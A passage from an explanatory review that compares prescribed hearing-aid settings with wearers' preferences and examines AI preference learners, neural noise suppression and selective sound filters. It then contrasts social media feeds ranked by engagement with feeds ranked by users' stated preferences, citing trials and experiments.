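So people can come to like a setting more while understanding less with it. The trial was small, and people with severe hearing loss often benefit little from extra treble, so the result is weak evidence about people with mild loss. It still weakens the argument that a client who has come to like the target must have been better off with it all along. Convery and Keidser advised clinicians to make such a transition only for a clinical reason, and to keep testing speech understanding throughout.

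### Extra treble in the laboratory and in daily life

A setting can also do well in a test and badly in ordinary use. *Investigating Real-World Benefits of High-Frequency Gain in Bone-Anchored Users* (Bosman, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) studied 19 people with bone-conduction devices, which attach to a skull implant and send sound to the inner ear as vibration. For four weeks, participants switched between the standard prescription and a programme with more gain above 1,100 Hz. A phone app prompted them to report how things sounded each time they switched.

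In the laboratory, the brighter programme's extra treble let people follow words in quiet at 36.9 dB instead of 39.1 dB, but it made no significant difference in noise. In daily life, people rated the brighter programme as louder in quiet places and in conversation. In noise, they rated it lower for sound quality, suitability and understanding speech. They kept the volume about 2 dB lower when they used it. At the end, nine people preferred the standard programme, six preferred the brighter one, and three had no preference.

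Over four weeks, ratings of sound quality rose at about the same rate with both programmes, presumably as people got used to the new device. Their liking for the programme with extra treble did not grow relative to the other.

The laboratory test may have favoured the brighter programme because it used speech at 37 dB, which is softer than people usually need to follow. The programme also lacked compression at high pitches. It gave 3 dB more gain than the standard programme for soft sounds and nearly 12 dB more for loud ones. The benefit therefore appeared with soft speech, where the extra gain was small, while the complaints came largely from louder situations, where it was greater. Bosman and colleagues suggest fast compression, which might keep the soft consonants without the harshness. Most of these participants also had fairly healthy inner ears, unlike people with age-related loss,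 so the result may not apply to ordinary hearing aids.

### The long-term interests at stake

A wearer who settles for too little gain risks missing soft speech for years, and perhaps withdrawing from conversations that take too much effort. But if the prescribed gain is unbearable, the wearer risks giving up the aid and losing all its benefit. Researchers have also asked whether untreated hearing loss speeds up the decline of memory and thinking in old age. If it does, wearers who choose less gain for comfort could be speeding up that decline without noticing it at the time.

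The ACHIEVE trial is the main test of that idea. *Hearing intervention versus health education control* reports that researchers randomly assigned 977 older Americans (average age 77) either to hearing treatment, which consisted of hearing aids and a series of sessions with an audiologist, or to a health education programme. Overall, treatment made no difference to cognitive decline. After three years, cognition had declined by 0.200 standard deviations in the treated group and 0.202 in the other, according to Scimex's *Hearing aids may reduce risk of cognitive decline*.

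The result was different for the 238 participants who came from a long-running study of heart health. They had more risk factors for cognitive decline and lower scores at the start. UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Hearing aids slow cognitive decline in older adults with hearing loss* reports that treatment slowed the decline in this group by 48 per cent. The researchers had planned to examine the group separately, which makes the finding more credible than one picked out afterwards, but it is still a subgroup result in a trial with no overall effect.

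A later analysis sorted participants by predicted risk instead. Hearing Health & Technology Matters' *Secondary Analysis of ACHIEVE Trial Finds Hearing Intervention Cuts Cognitive Decline* reports that decline was 62 per cent slower with treatment among those at highest risk. This analysis used the same trial, so it refines the earlier finding but does not independently confirm it. People at lower risk decline slowly with or without treatment, so any effect may take more than three years to show.

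The researchers planned to follow participants for six years in total. BiotechHunter's *ACHIEVE Brain Health Follow-Up Study* lists 629 people in the extension, which was due to finish in June 2026. The control group could get hearing aids after the third year, so the extension compares early with late treatment. In September 2026, Strom's *ACHIEVE Study Links Hearing Treatment to Slower Rise in Brain-Health Biomarker* reported a new analysis in which treatment was associated with a slower rise in a blood marker of inflammation and degeneration in the brain.

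The results of CHOICE, a Chinese trial of 703 people with both hearing loss and mild cognitive impairment, came out later that month. *新研究证实佩戴助听器可逆转老年轻度认知障碍* (江, 2026) reports that over two years, 15.34 per cent of those with professionally fitted aids returned to normal cognition, compared with 2.36 per cent of those without. Fewer people with aids developed dementia (3.09 per cent, against 4.74), but that difference could be due to chance.

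Both trials compared treatment with no treatment, not one setting with another, so they provide no evidence that an aid set 5 or 10 dB below target protects cognition any less than one that meets it. A clinician who cited ACHIEVE to talk a client out of a softer setting would go well beyond the data. The trials are much more relevant to whether someone should wear an aid at all, at least for people at high risk.

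### An exact setting in a drawer or a softer one every day

Many people who own hearing aids do not use them. *Hearing aids* (Hoppe and Hesse, 2017) cites an Australian study in which 24 per cent of owners never used theirs. In an Israeli survey, 17 per cent of respondents did not wear theirs regularly and complained that the aids amplified background noise too much and helped too little. Among 30 older people who wore only one aid, nearly all said that two were too loud and disturbing.

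A softer setting can give more total benefit than the target if people wear the device for longer. Suppose the softer setting gives 80 per cent as much benefit per hour. Someone who wears the device for ten hours a day at that setting gets as much benefit as from eight hours at the target. That is twice what they would get if they could tolerate the target for only four hours. But if they would wear the device all day at either setting, they would get a fifth less benefit from the softer one.

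Some hours of wear matter more than others. A person who uses a loud, clear setting only for family dinners and medical appointments may be using it sensibly. The calculation also assumes that a softer setting leads people to wear their aids more, which the trials do not establish. In the 2017 placebo trial, the placebo aids added no gain, which is the softest possible setting, yet people wore them for about an hour a day less than the aids that audiologists had set to target. Comfort probably increases wear only when the aid is also useful.

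The softer setting makes most sense for someone who is about to give up on hearing aids. Wearing them regularly may also make it easier to increase the gain later, since Wentzel and colleagues found some signs that people who use their aids for more than four hours a day improve more. However, greater benefit could be the reason those people wear their aids longer. Someone who already wears aids on a soft setting all day is no longer held back by discomfort and could try more gain for a few weeks with little risk.

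A clinician needs the aid's own record of use to tell these two people apart. In *The Effect of Hearing Aid Use on Cognition in Older Adults*, 31 per cent of participants said, 18 months after fitting, that they wore their aids at least 90 per cent of the time, but their logs showed between 60 and 90 per cent.

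## AI systems that learn or decide what a listener hears

A hearing aid that logs what its wearer does can use the log to change its settings. Some experimental systems ask people to choose between sounds and work out a setting from their answers. Others control which sounds reach the ear, by removing background noise or picking out one voice. Researchers can compare a learned setting with a prescribed target, as they do with a setting that someone chose by ear, but there is no prescribed target for which sounds a machine selects.

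### How a preference learner works

A preference learner is a program that uses a person's choices to find a setting for them. Typically it plays the same sound with two settings and asks which is better. It then updates its estimate of how much the person likes each setting and uses the estimates to pick the next pair. After enough rounds it keeps the setting with the highest estimate. Comparing two sounds demands little of the listener's memory, and hearing researchers have used such comparisons for about half a century, according to Tasnim, Ni and colleagues (2024) in *A Review of Machine Learning Approaches for the Personalization of Amplification*.

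One common way to do the updating gives each setting a score and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

When two options have equal scores, the program gives each a 50 per cent chance of being picked. A one-point lead raises the higher-scored option's chance to 73 per cent. Suppose A has a score of 1 and B a score of 0, and the person picks B. The program had given that answer only a 27 per cent chance, so it makes a fairly large correction, perhaps lowering A to 0.63 and raising B to 0.37. If the person had picked A, as predicted, each score would have moved by only about 0.13. A careless answer can therefore make the scores worse by more than a careful one improves them, which matters because many listeners choose inconsistently.

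The learner also has to choose which settings to try next. If it plays only settings close to the current favourite, it may never find a better one further away, but the listener will hear many bad settings if it keeps trying unfamiliar ones. Bandit, Bayesian and reinforcement-learning methods handle this trade-off differently.

A bandit method tries options from a fixed list and gradually concentrates on the ones that do best. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", where a gambler has to divide a limited number of plays among machines with unknown odds. Tasnim and colleagues describe a version for over-the-counter hearing aids. Its designers started with 24 adjustable values, divided the possible combinations into presets, and had the program find each person's best preset through a series of comparisons. Presets keep the number of comparisons manageable, but they limit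 each person to the settings on the list.

A Bayesian method can search a continuous range of settings. It estimates how much the person would like each one and how uncertain that estimate is. Rajagopalan, Wei and Roy Choudhury (2024), in *Sample-Constrained Black Box Optimization for Audio Personalization*, use a rule called expected improvement to pick the next setting. If f* is the best rating so far and f(h) is the unknown rating of a new setting h, the program picks the h with the largest value of

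EI(h) = E[max(f(h) − f*, 0)]

where E means the average over everything the model considers possible. Suppose the best rating so far is 7 out of 10. A similar setting will almost certainly get 7.2, so its expected improvement is 0.2. A very different one is equally likely to get 4 or 10. Its average is only 7, but its expected improvement is half of 3, or 1.5, so the program tries it next. This is an efficient way to search, though half the time the listener hears something much worse than what they already had. That is tolerable in a laboratory and less so at a family dinner.

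Rajagopalan and colleagues tested their method on three volunteers with normal hearing, using audio altered to imitate hearing loss. The volunteers rated whole settings and also answered questions about single tones, as in a hearing test. The method needed 25 ratings and five tone questions to match or improve on a setting calculated from an ordinary audiogram. With 15 ratings or fewer, the audiogram-based setting did at least as well. This suggests that a few minutes of clinical testing already reveal a lot, although a test on three volunteers with simulated hearing loss is limited evidence.

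### Reinforcement learning from a listener's choices

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns which ones earn a high reward. Training usually takes thousands of attempts, far more than a person would be willing to judge. Alamdari, Lobarinas and Kehtarnavaz (2020), in *Personalization of Hearing Aid Compression by Human-In-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this problem by training two neural networks. Each participant first compared 210 pairs of sentences in restaurant babble, in seven sessions of 30. The first network learned to predict those choices. The second then trained for 6,000 steps, adjusting the hearing aid's compression and receiving its reward from the first network instead of the person.

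In a final comparison using 60 sentences, five adults with mild to moderate hearing loss chose the learned setting nearly seven times as often as the one prescribed by the DSL formula. But the options were extreme, because in each of five frequency bands the program could only keep the prescribed compression ratio or multiply it by four. Everyone ended up with the larger value in two or three bands, which raised a typical ratio there from about 1.2:1 to nearly 5:1. Compression that strong may make babble less harsh, but it also flattens the differences in level that help people recognise speech. The study did not test whether the participants understood more or less speech with the learned setting.

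The pandemic had also forced the team to work by video call. Participants tested their own hearing on a website and listened at home, so nobody could check how loud the sound was at the ear. The team then tested the learned setting on the same kind of sentences and babble it had been trained on, so it remains unclear how well it would work with a soft voice or in a quiet room.

In the same article, Alamdari and colleagues ran a computer simulation of a user who gave poor answers. The first network could not learn what this user liked, so the second learned the wrong setting. Yet the reward kept rising during training because it was only the first network's prediction, so the failure could not be detected from the reward alone.

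Two other studies, with ten participants each, used inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from a person's choices to the scores that would explain them. Both included people with mild to moderately severe hearing loss. One adjusted compression, and the other, *Personalization of Hearing Aid Fitting Based on Adaptive Dynamic Range Optimization*, adjusted a method that keeps changing the gain to hold sound at a comfortable level. Tasnim and colleagues report that participants significantly preferred the learned settings in both studies. They also tested word recognition in noise and found it no worse, but with ten people in each study, a moderate loss of understanding could easily have gone undetected.

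### The question shapes the answer

Even if a learner predicts choices perfectly, the settings it selects depend on the question listeners answer. In a study that Tasnim and colleagues describe, 20 people with hearing loss compared a manufacturer's prescription with a version that had less gain around 1,000 Hz. They liked the two equally overall, but preferred the full prescription for understanding speech and the reduced version for comfort. They also preferred the full prescription with soft speech and the reduced one with cafeteria noise. A learner trained only on answers to "Which is more comfortable?" in a cafeteria would therefore settle on less gain, and would have no basis for restoring it when somebody spoke softly.

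SoundSense Learn, a Bayesian method that runs in a smartphone app, has been tested better than most. Twenty people with hearing loss used it in 12 recorded situations, aiming for sound quality in some, comfort in others and clear speech in the rest. Their settings improved sound quality. Hanegan, Andos and colleagues (2026) add in *Hearing Smarter* that comfort improved in traffic noise, but speech clarity did not improve even when that was the goal. Neither a person's audiogram nor the size of the change predicted who would benefit.

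A prescribed target already prioritizes speech, so a preference learner may have little room to improve it. The learner has more room to improve sound quality and comfort.

### Learning from clinicians instead of wearers

A neural network can also learn settings without asking the wearer anything. Mondol, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning-Based Hearing Aid Fitting Personalization Using Clinical Fitting Data*, trained a network on the records of 900 patients at a hospital in Korea and tested it on another 78. The network used each patient's hearing thresholds to predict the gains that the audiologist had finally set. The team took this approach because most fitting formulas were developed around English, and Korean speech has less energy at high pitches.

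The article calls the audiologists' settings the "preferred" gain. These settings may partly reflect what patients wanted, because audiologists often adjust an aid in response to complaints. But the records reflect a patient's wishes only where the patient spoke up and the audiologist agreed. If patients rarely complain about soft speech they never noticed, a network trained on these records will copy the omission. Nobody listened with the predicted settings, so the study measures how closely software can match audiologists' choices, not whether patients would hear better.

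Even the imitation is hard to assess. The average error was 5.42 per cent, and adding age, sex and ear type lowered it only to 5.25 per cent. Mondol and colleagues say their network beat the manufacturer's software, whose error they give as 5.47 per cent. However, their table seems to give that figure as the network's own error on the manufacturer's settings, and the difference is tiny under either reading.

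Other networks copy a formula. *NeuroAMP* (2025) describes one that takes in sound and an audiogram and amplifies the sound much as an older NAL formula combined with compression would. In a blind test, twenty people with normal hearing compared the two through a simulation of hearing loss, and the article concludes that the network effectively reproduces the formula's performance. Belitz, Ali and Hansen (2021), in *Estimating hearing aid fitting presets with machine learning–based clustering strategies*, grouped audiograms and past fittings from across the United States to suggest starting points for new patients.

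| Kind of system | What it learns from | Who listened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoundSense Learn | The wearer's comparisons | 20 people with hearing loss | Better sound quality, no gain in speech clarity |
| Deep reinforcement learning | 210 comparisons by the wearer | 5 people with hearing loss | Chosen nearly 7 times as often as DSL; no speech test |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | The wearer's comparisons | 10 people with hearing loss in each of two studies | Preferred to the standard fitting; word recognition no worse |
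| Korean network | Audiologists' final settings for 900 patients | Nobody | Predicts audiologists' settings with an error of about 5 per cent |
| NeuroAMP | A formula's output | 20 people with simulated hearing loss | Similar to the formula |

The training data determine whose judgement a user gets, though all of these systems could be advertised as "personalised by AI". A network trained on clinicians' records gives the user a typical clinician's decision, including any habits that clinicians share. One trained on the user's own comparisons reflects what they preferred at the time, at least for the sounds it played.

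Many systems will probably mix the two. Tasnim and colleagues describe a model that starts with what other listeners preferred and revises this guess as the new user answers questions. It predicted preferences better than two alternatives. Starting this way reduces the number of questions needed, but someone with unusual tastes has to answer more of them before the program moves away from the majority's setting.

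### Removing noise with a neural network

Gain adjusts loudness according to pitch, so it cannot separate a voice from a clattering dishwasher at the same pitch. Older noise reduction also separated them poorly. Hanegan and colleagues note that conventional single-microphone methods make listening more comfortable and less tiring but do not increase the number of words people understand. Directional microphones do help, but only if the voice and the noise come from different directions.

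Neural noise suppression relies on what speech sounds like. A dedicated chip in the Phonak Audéo Sphere, a current hearing aid, divides incoming sound into 64 frequencies. A network then estimates how much of the sound at each frequency is speech and produces a mask, a set of values that preserve the speech and reduce the rest. The aid applies the mask, amplifies what remains, and repeats the process continuously. *Electromyographic responses of the auriculomotor system during effortful listening* reports that the network has 4.5 million parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) and learned from 22 million sound samples. According to the manufacturer, it can raise speech relative to noise by up to 10 dB in ideal conditions.

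In *The Effect of Deep Neural Network Implementation on Speech Recognition, Listening Effort*, Folkeard, Ashkanichenarlogh and colleagues (2026) tested this aid on 20 experienced users with an average age of 76. They compared four programmes: no processing, the neural network alone, directional microphones with conventional noise reduction, and directional microphones with the network. Without knowing which programme they were hearing, participants repeated passages from the Connected Speech Test, with speech and noise equally loud, and then rated the sound. The test was not independent, because several of the researchers work for Sonova, which makes Phonak aids.

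On average, the network with directional microphones gave the best speech scores, about 14 points better than no processing and 8 points better than directional microphones with conventional noise reduction. It also had the best average ratings for clarity, overall impression and listening effort. Listeners' preferences mostly matched how well they understood speech in this test.

The network alone was no better than no processing when the speaker was in front and the noise was six other people talking. In the same condition, both directional programmes improved scores by about 25 percentage points, with or without the network. The network alone probably didn't help because the target and the noise were both speech, and it had no way to identify which voice the listener wanted. Directional microphones favour whoever is in front. That is usually the person the wearer wants to hear, but not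 when the wearer is watching the road and listening to a passenger.

With steady noise and the speaker at the side, speech-understanding scores were high, from 89 to 95 per cent, with no significant difference between programmes. For overall impression, people still rated the two programmes that used the network about 1.4 points out of 10 higher than no processing. A speech test alone would not have shown this benefit. The wearer's own judgement is also a better measure of this kind of benefit than a formula.

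*DNN-Based Noise Reduction Significantly Improves Bimodal Benefit in Background Noise* reports on a study of people with a cochlear implant in one ear and a hearing aid in the other. In noise, adding the hearing aid gave them an average benefit of 40 per cent with neural noise reduction and 21 per cent with a conventional aid. Some participants scored so close to the maximum that the test could not show their full benefit.

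Results from research models can be larger still. Hanegan and colleagues cite improvements of roughly 46 to 65 percentage points in speech understanding for people with hearing loss. Their review covers 46 studies up to August 2025, but 20 of them had no human listeners, only two ran the model on the hearing device itself, and only one tested people with hearing loss in everyday conditions. Half of the models were too slow for a hearing aid, which has about 5 to 10 milliseconds to process sound before wearers begin to notice an echo in their own voice. The review leaves out unpublished commercial software, so products may be further along than the models it covers.

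How strongly a hearing aid should suppress noise depends partly on taste. *Preferred Strength of Noise Reduction for Normally Hearing and Hearing-Impaired Listeners* found that listeners fell into three groups by preference. It also cites a survey of 251 audiologists, in which 58 per cent used the manufacturer's default for noise reduction and 38 per cent relied on their own expertise. So in most clinics the manufacturer makes this decision, and few wearers compare the alternatives.

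### Picking out a voice or a kind of sound

Noise suppression treats speech as wanted and nearly everything else as unwanted. Newer research systems let the user decide, and *Fine-grained Soundscape Control for Augmented Hearing* (Oh, Itani et al., 2026) describes several. With semantic hearing, the user picks one class of sound, such as birdsong, from a list, and the system removes the rest. With target speech hearing, the user selects a voice by looking at the speaker once. Another kind of assistant works out whom the wearer is talking to and isolates that conversation without instruction. This saves effort, but the machine makes the choice, and someone trying to join the conversation could be hard to hear.

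Oh and colleagues' own system, Aurchestra, can handle up to five classes of sound at once. It has two parts. A program on the user's phone listens for 20 classes, including speech, music, sirens, car horns, crying babies and typing, and displays the ones it detects. The user taps the sounds they want and sets a volume for each. A second network then separates those sounds from the mixture in pieces of 6 milliseconds. If s₁ to sₖ are the separated sounds and v₁ to vₖ the chosen volumes, the user hears

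output = v₁s₁ + v₂s₂ + … + vₖsₖ

The output mix contains only the sounds the user has selected. Every other sound is set to zero volume, whether the user rejected it, overlooked it or never had the option. For example, the user cannot select a bicycle bell because the system has no class for it. An ordinary hearing aid set too low makes a bell fainter, but this kind of filter is designed to remove it.

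Five people wore the headset in offices, streets and parks and recorded what it picked up. Seventeen listeners then rated the recordings on five-point scales. Compared with the unprocessed sound, Aurchestra raised ratings for background noise suppression by 1.54 points and for overall experience by 0.95, and the wanted sounds stayed about as clear. The listeners did not take a speech test, and because they were judging finished recordings, they did not risk missing something that mattered.

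### Missed and damaged sounds

With five sounds playing at once, the detector found roughly 90 per cent of those present, and up to 18 per cent of the labels it displayed were wrong. A sound that it misses does not appear on the menu, so the user has no prompt to select it. The detector's accuracy in this test was 93.2 per cent, but that figure is less useful because it counts every class on the list, including the 15 that were absent. A detector that never reported anything would have scored 75 per cent in the same test, and 95 per cent with only one sound playing.

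Oh and colleagues scored the detector on each class of sound, using a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. With five sounds playing, alarm clocks scored 0.97, sirens 0.85, car horns 0.82 and speech 0.80. Hammering, door knocks, breaking glass and gunshots all scored below 0.75, because they are short bangs that the detector confuses with one another. Confusing a hammer with a door knock is a nuisance, but a listener who has muted hammering might not hear a window break.

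Separation can also damage a sound that the user did select. On an outside collection of recordings, the system performed almost as well on average as it had on the team's own. For the four sirens in that collection, however, the extracted sound was 13 dB further from the original than the unprocessed mixture was. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that four recordings are too few to estimate how often this happens, but the result shows that a system can perform well on average and still fail on a sound that matters for safety.

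The detector is also too slow for brief sounds such as car horns. It analyses five seconds of sound and then needs another 1.6 to 3.3 seconds to process it, depending on the phone, so a horn would stop before it appeared in the menu. People would have to select car horns in advance and leave them on, and the team suggests letting users pin such sounds permanently. Separating the sounds takes about 15 milliseconds in total, which meets the team's limit of 20 milliseconds but not the 5 to 10 that Hanegan and colleagues give for hearing aids.

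Other designs protect warnings automatically. Hanegan and colleagues caution that aggressive noise removal may weaken safety sounds, and list two systems built to prevent this. One is a network that learned to keep fire alarms and car horns while suppressing other noise. The other runs on a smartphone and detects warning sounds before noise reduction begins, shows them on the screen and lets them through. Alarms are an easy case in one respect, because almost everyone agrees that people should hear them.

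### No prescribed target for what to hear

Apart from alarms, it is much harder to say what a filter should let through than how much a device should amplify sound. A gain formula has a stated goal, understanding speech at a comfortable loudness, and researchers can check whether a setting achieves it. People may reject that goal, but they can find out how much less speech they would understand as a result. No equivalent formula specifies which voices or sounds a person should hear. A stranger's conversation on the bus is noise to most passengers, but it may be the most useful sound there for someone who has just moved to the country and is learning the language.

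The usual performance measures do not show whether a system has chosen the right target. Engineers report how much a system raises the level of the target relative to everything else. By that measure, Aurchestra achieved about 12 dB for a single sound, compared with 7 dB for the earlier semantic hearing network. Somebody has to name the target before anyone can calculate the figure, so a system that perfectly isolated the wrong person's voice would still score very well.

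Speech tests have the same limitation, because the researcher decides which voice the listener should follow. In one study reviewed by Hanegan and colleagues, a network separated the voices of two people talking at once for 15 listeners with hearing loss. It improved their scores by about 37 points when they had to follow only one talker, but by about 13 when they had to attend to both. The second task is closer to a dinner party, where people follow one conversation while paying some attention to another.

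Learning from the user's choices is also harder here than with gain, where the user hears both of the settings being compared. If a filter removes a neighbour's greeting, the user does not know there was anything to hear and so has no reason to correct the filter. The system could easily count the lack of complaints as approval.

### What people say they want

Oh and colleagues surveyed seven people who had tried Aurchestra's menu, allowing them to choose more than one answer about how sounds should be selected. Five liked a system that suggests sounds for them to approve or adjust, three liked fully automatic detection, and three liked presets for particular situations. Only one wanted to do everything by hand. Most wanted to focus on two sounds at a time. Speech was the sound they most often wanted to hear, and several mentioned safety sounds such as alarms and car horns. Seven people are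 too few to represent the public, and having just used a menu of suggestions may have made them more favourable to one.

A larger survey also found that people want to keep some control. Tran, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Envisioning Audio Augmented Reality in Everyday Life*, questioned 74 people, recruited mainly through social media, university posters and online groups. Most wanted to adjust an audio augmented reality system by hand, or to set their preferences once and let it operate within those limits. A majority also accepted more automatic modes, but opinions on these were more divided. Some distrusted automation because it "never get[s] it quite right". Another wrote that "if I am not controlling an item, then someone else is". Others did not want to be bothered with settings.

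Five of the researchers also kept diaries of the sounds in their own lives for three weeks, which revealed conflicts that a questionnaire might miss. One wanted less noise from other people but thought that removing a voice completely might feel unnatural. Another wanted a car horn to be less of a shock but still alarming. A third, waiting for coffee with music playing, wanted to hear only their name or their drink. These requests call for partial filtering that depends on the situation, which a list of sounds to switch on or off would not provide.

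Nearly everyone in this second study was imagining a device they had never used, and 41 per cent of those surveyed had no experience of anything similar. Their answers reflect their preferences at one moment. People who had used a selective filter for several months, and had later learned what it removed, might want something quite different.

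## What social media feeds show about choices and considered preferences

Most social media feeds learn what to show users from their behaviour, without asking them anything. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of behaviour, including whether the user would reply to a tweet, repost it or linger on it for at least two minutes. Such behaviour, known as engagement, expresses momentary preferences, and a platform can record it from everyone who scrolls.

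Researchers can test other rankings without the company's help, because a browser extension can rearrange a feed before it appears on the screen. One such experiment followed 9,386 people for six months, far more people than in any trial of hearing-aid settings. This research can show what happens when a machine selects content by people's momentary preferences, and what changes when it selects by something else.

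### A user with two selves

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to the host of a party. When a guest empties a bowl of potato crisps, the host assumes the guest enjoyed them and refills the bowl, although the guest may be hoping someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right, but the empty bowl would have looked the same.

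Their model divides the user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. The impulsive self reacts to the item on the screen. If the item appeals to it, the user goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the feed in the first place. Four quantities determine what happens:

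- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self.
- W is what the user could have got from spending the same time elsewhere.
- q, the "span", is the chance after each item that the reflective self still wants more.
- p, the "moreishness", is the chance that an item carries the impulsive self on to the next.

While the reflective self is still interested, each item brings a net gain of v − W, and this lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that the reflective self has had enough, but the impulsive self may keep scrolling, for another p/(1 − p) items on average. Each of these costs W and gives nothing back. Adding the two parts together gives

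value of a visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

length of a visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Moreishness makes visits longer and less valuable. Suppose an item is worth 1.5, the time it takes is worth 1, and the span is 0.9, so the user wants ten items on average. With no moreishness, the user sees ten items and gains 0.5 from each, for a net value of 5. If moreishness is 0.8, the user scrolls through four more items, which take time worth 4 and reduce the net value of the visit to 1.

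| Feed | Items wanted | Unwanted items | Length of visit | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moreishness 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Moreishness 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| Moreishness 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| Moreishness 0.83 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| Moreishness 0.9 | 10 | 9, if the user visited | 0, because the user stays away | 0 |
| Moreishness 0, longer span | 14 | 0 | 14 | 7 |

A company that measured only the length of visits could not distinguish the feed with a moreishness of 0.8 from the one with a longer span. Both raise the average from 10 items to 14, but the first is worth 1 to the user and the second 7. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only moreishness, the setting with the longest visits leaves the user with no net value. Raising moreishness slightly further makes the user quit. The company's tests would keep showing longer visits until the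 user suddenly left.

More use can be a good sign even when the content is moreish, because a gripping video may also be a better one. Value and use then rise together for a while before value starts to fall. Engagement can also mislead without impulsive scrolling, for example when a long series of instructional videos replaces a short one that would have been enough. According to the model, engagement is a good guide when nothing on the platform is very moreish and all the content has roughly the same value.

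Hours of hearing-aid use are ambiguous too, since the placebo group in the 2017 trial wore useless aids for six hours a day. People may wear a hearing aid out of hope or politeness, but they are unlikely to wear one compulsively.

### What the model assumes

The model's most important assumption is the value judgement that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones and that the impulsive self's enjoyment has no weight. If someone spends an evening watching silly videos and afterwards thinks they should have read a book, the model counts the evening as wasted. That person might reasonably say that they enjoyed the videos and only regretted it out of snobbery.

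The model also assumes that users can predict what an average visit will be worth to them and stay away if that value is negative. Nobody in the model keeps returning to a feed that leaves them worse off on average, so it may understate the harm to real people who do. Kleinberg and colleagues cite research suggesting that habit is a major cause of overuse, but habits cannot form in the model because each item is an independent draw from the same pool and the user's tastes never change.

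They also assume, generously, that the company is trying to make its users happy. They do this to show that good intentions are not enough if the company takes behaviour as proof of what people want. A company could learn more by surveying people after their visits and checking whether satisfaction rises or falls as visits get longer. It could track how many people come back as well as how long they stay.

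None of this shows how much of the time people spend on any real feed is unwanted. For that, somebody has to ask them.

### Engagement against stated preference

Milli and colleagues surveyed 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the platform's engagement ranking would have shown, and the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, which a chronological feed would have shown. Participants saw all of these tweets in random order and said what emotions each author expressed, how the tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also rated the slant, any hostility to the other side, and how the tweet affected their view of each side.

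Tweets selected by engagement ranking were angrier than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's or the author's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations on each measure. After reading them, readers felt worse about their political opponents and reported more anger, sadness and anxiety, but also more happiness.

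Overall, people wanted the tweets that engagement ranking chose slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted the political tweets it chose less, by 0.18. Twitter's own tests had found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform. These results suggest that behaviour is a tolerable guide to what people say they want from most content, but a poor one for political content.

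The researchers then simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They scored each of a person's roughly 20 tweets 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and -1 if they did not, and kept the ten with the highest scores. This selection contained less anger and partisan hostility than the engagement ranking, and its tweets had made people happier. Some of that improvement was almost guaranteed, because people had reported their feelings and preferences about the same tweets in one sitting.

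Selecting tweets by what readers said they wanted had a less welcome side effect. The new selection was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. It was less hostile because it left out attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. It also did not significantly improve how readers felt about their opponents.

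Milli and colleagues suggest that users' preference for their own political side may be more deliberate than an impulse. They contrast their result with a study of Facebook in which ranking by stated preference reduced favouritism towards people of the user's own race or religion. Political favouritism may survive reflection when those other kinds do not.

Many tweets had the same score, and the first simulation broke ties at random. When the researchers instead broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the other side, the feed became much less hostile and did not increase exposure to the reader's own side. This is a promising compromise, but the researchers chose the tie-breaking rule, and users had not asked for it.

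Nobody used the stated-preference feed, and it was drawn from a pool of only about 20 tweets, half of which engagement ranking had selected. People might have welcomed civil tweets from the other side if the pool had contained more of them. Experiments that rearrange existing feeds often have this limitation. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), for instance, 141 people compared Twitter's ranking with rankings based on particular values, but every tweet came from their own engagement-ranked feed.

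An answer given seconds after reading a tweet also falls short of a considered preference. It is more deliberate than a click, but the person has not spent time using the feed that such answers would produce.

### Turning the algorithm off, and on

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta ran the first large experiments to change people's feeds for longer periods. They replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. These users saw different political content and used the platforms less, but after three months their political attitudes and their hostility to the other party had not detectably changed.

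*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) offers an alternative to the interpretation that ranking has little influence on what people think. It is based on an experiment with 4,965 users of X (formerly Twitter) in the summer of 2023. The platform let people choose between an algorithmic feed, which was the default, and a chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two for about seven weeks and paid them to stay on it. Some people had the algorithm switched on, others had it switched off, and the rest kept the feed they already used.

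People who switched from X's chronological feed to its algorithmic feed used X more, and their opinions on policy and current events became more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25 per cent of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching from the algorithmic to the chronological feed had no detectable effect on political views. Neither change affected wellbeing, party loyalty or hostility between the parties.

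The asymmetry probably arose because the algorithm had introduced people to new accounts, especially those of conservative activists, which they then followed. Those accounts remained in the chronological feed, so turning the algorithm off does not restore the feed a user would have had without it. Among people who had spent the seven weeks on the algorithm, even their chronological feed would have contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts.

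This also makes the chronological feed weaker evidence of deliberate choice, because an algorithm may have suggested many of the accounts in it. Milli and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with their own comparison.

The explanation is plausible but not certain. Only 24 per cent of participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand, and choosing it takes some effort. They were older and better educated than the other participants, and used X more often. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but the two groups could have differed in unmeasured ways, such as in their desire for control.

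### Moving hostile posts up or down

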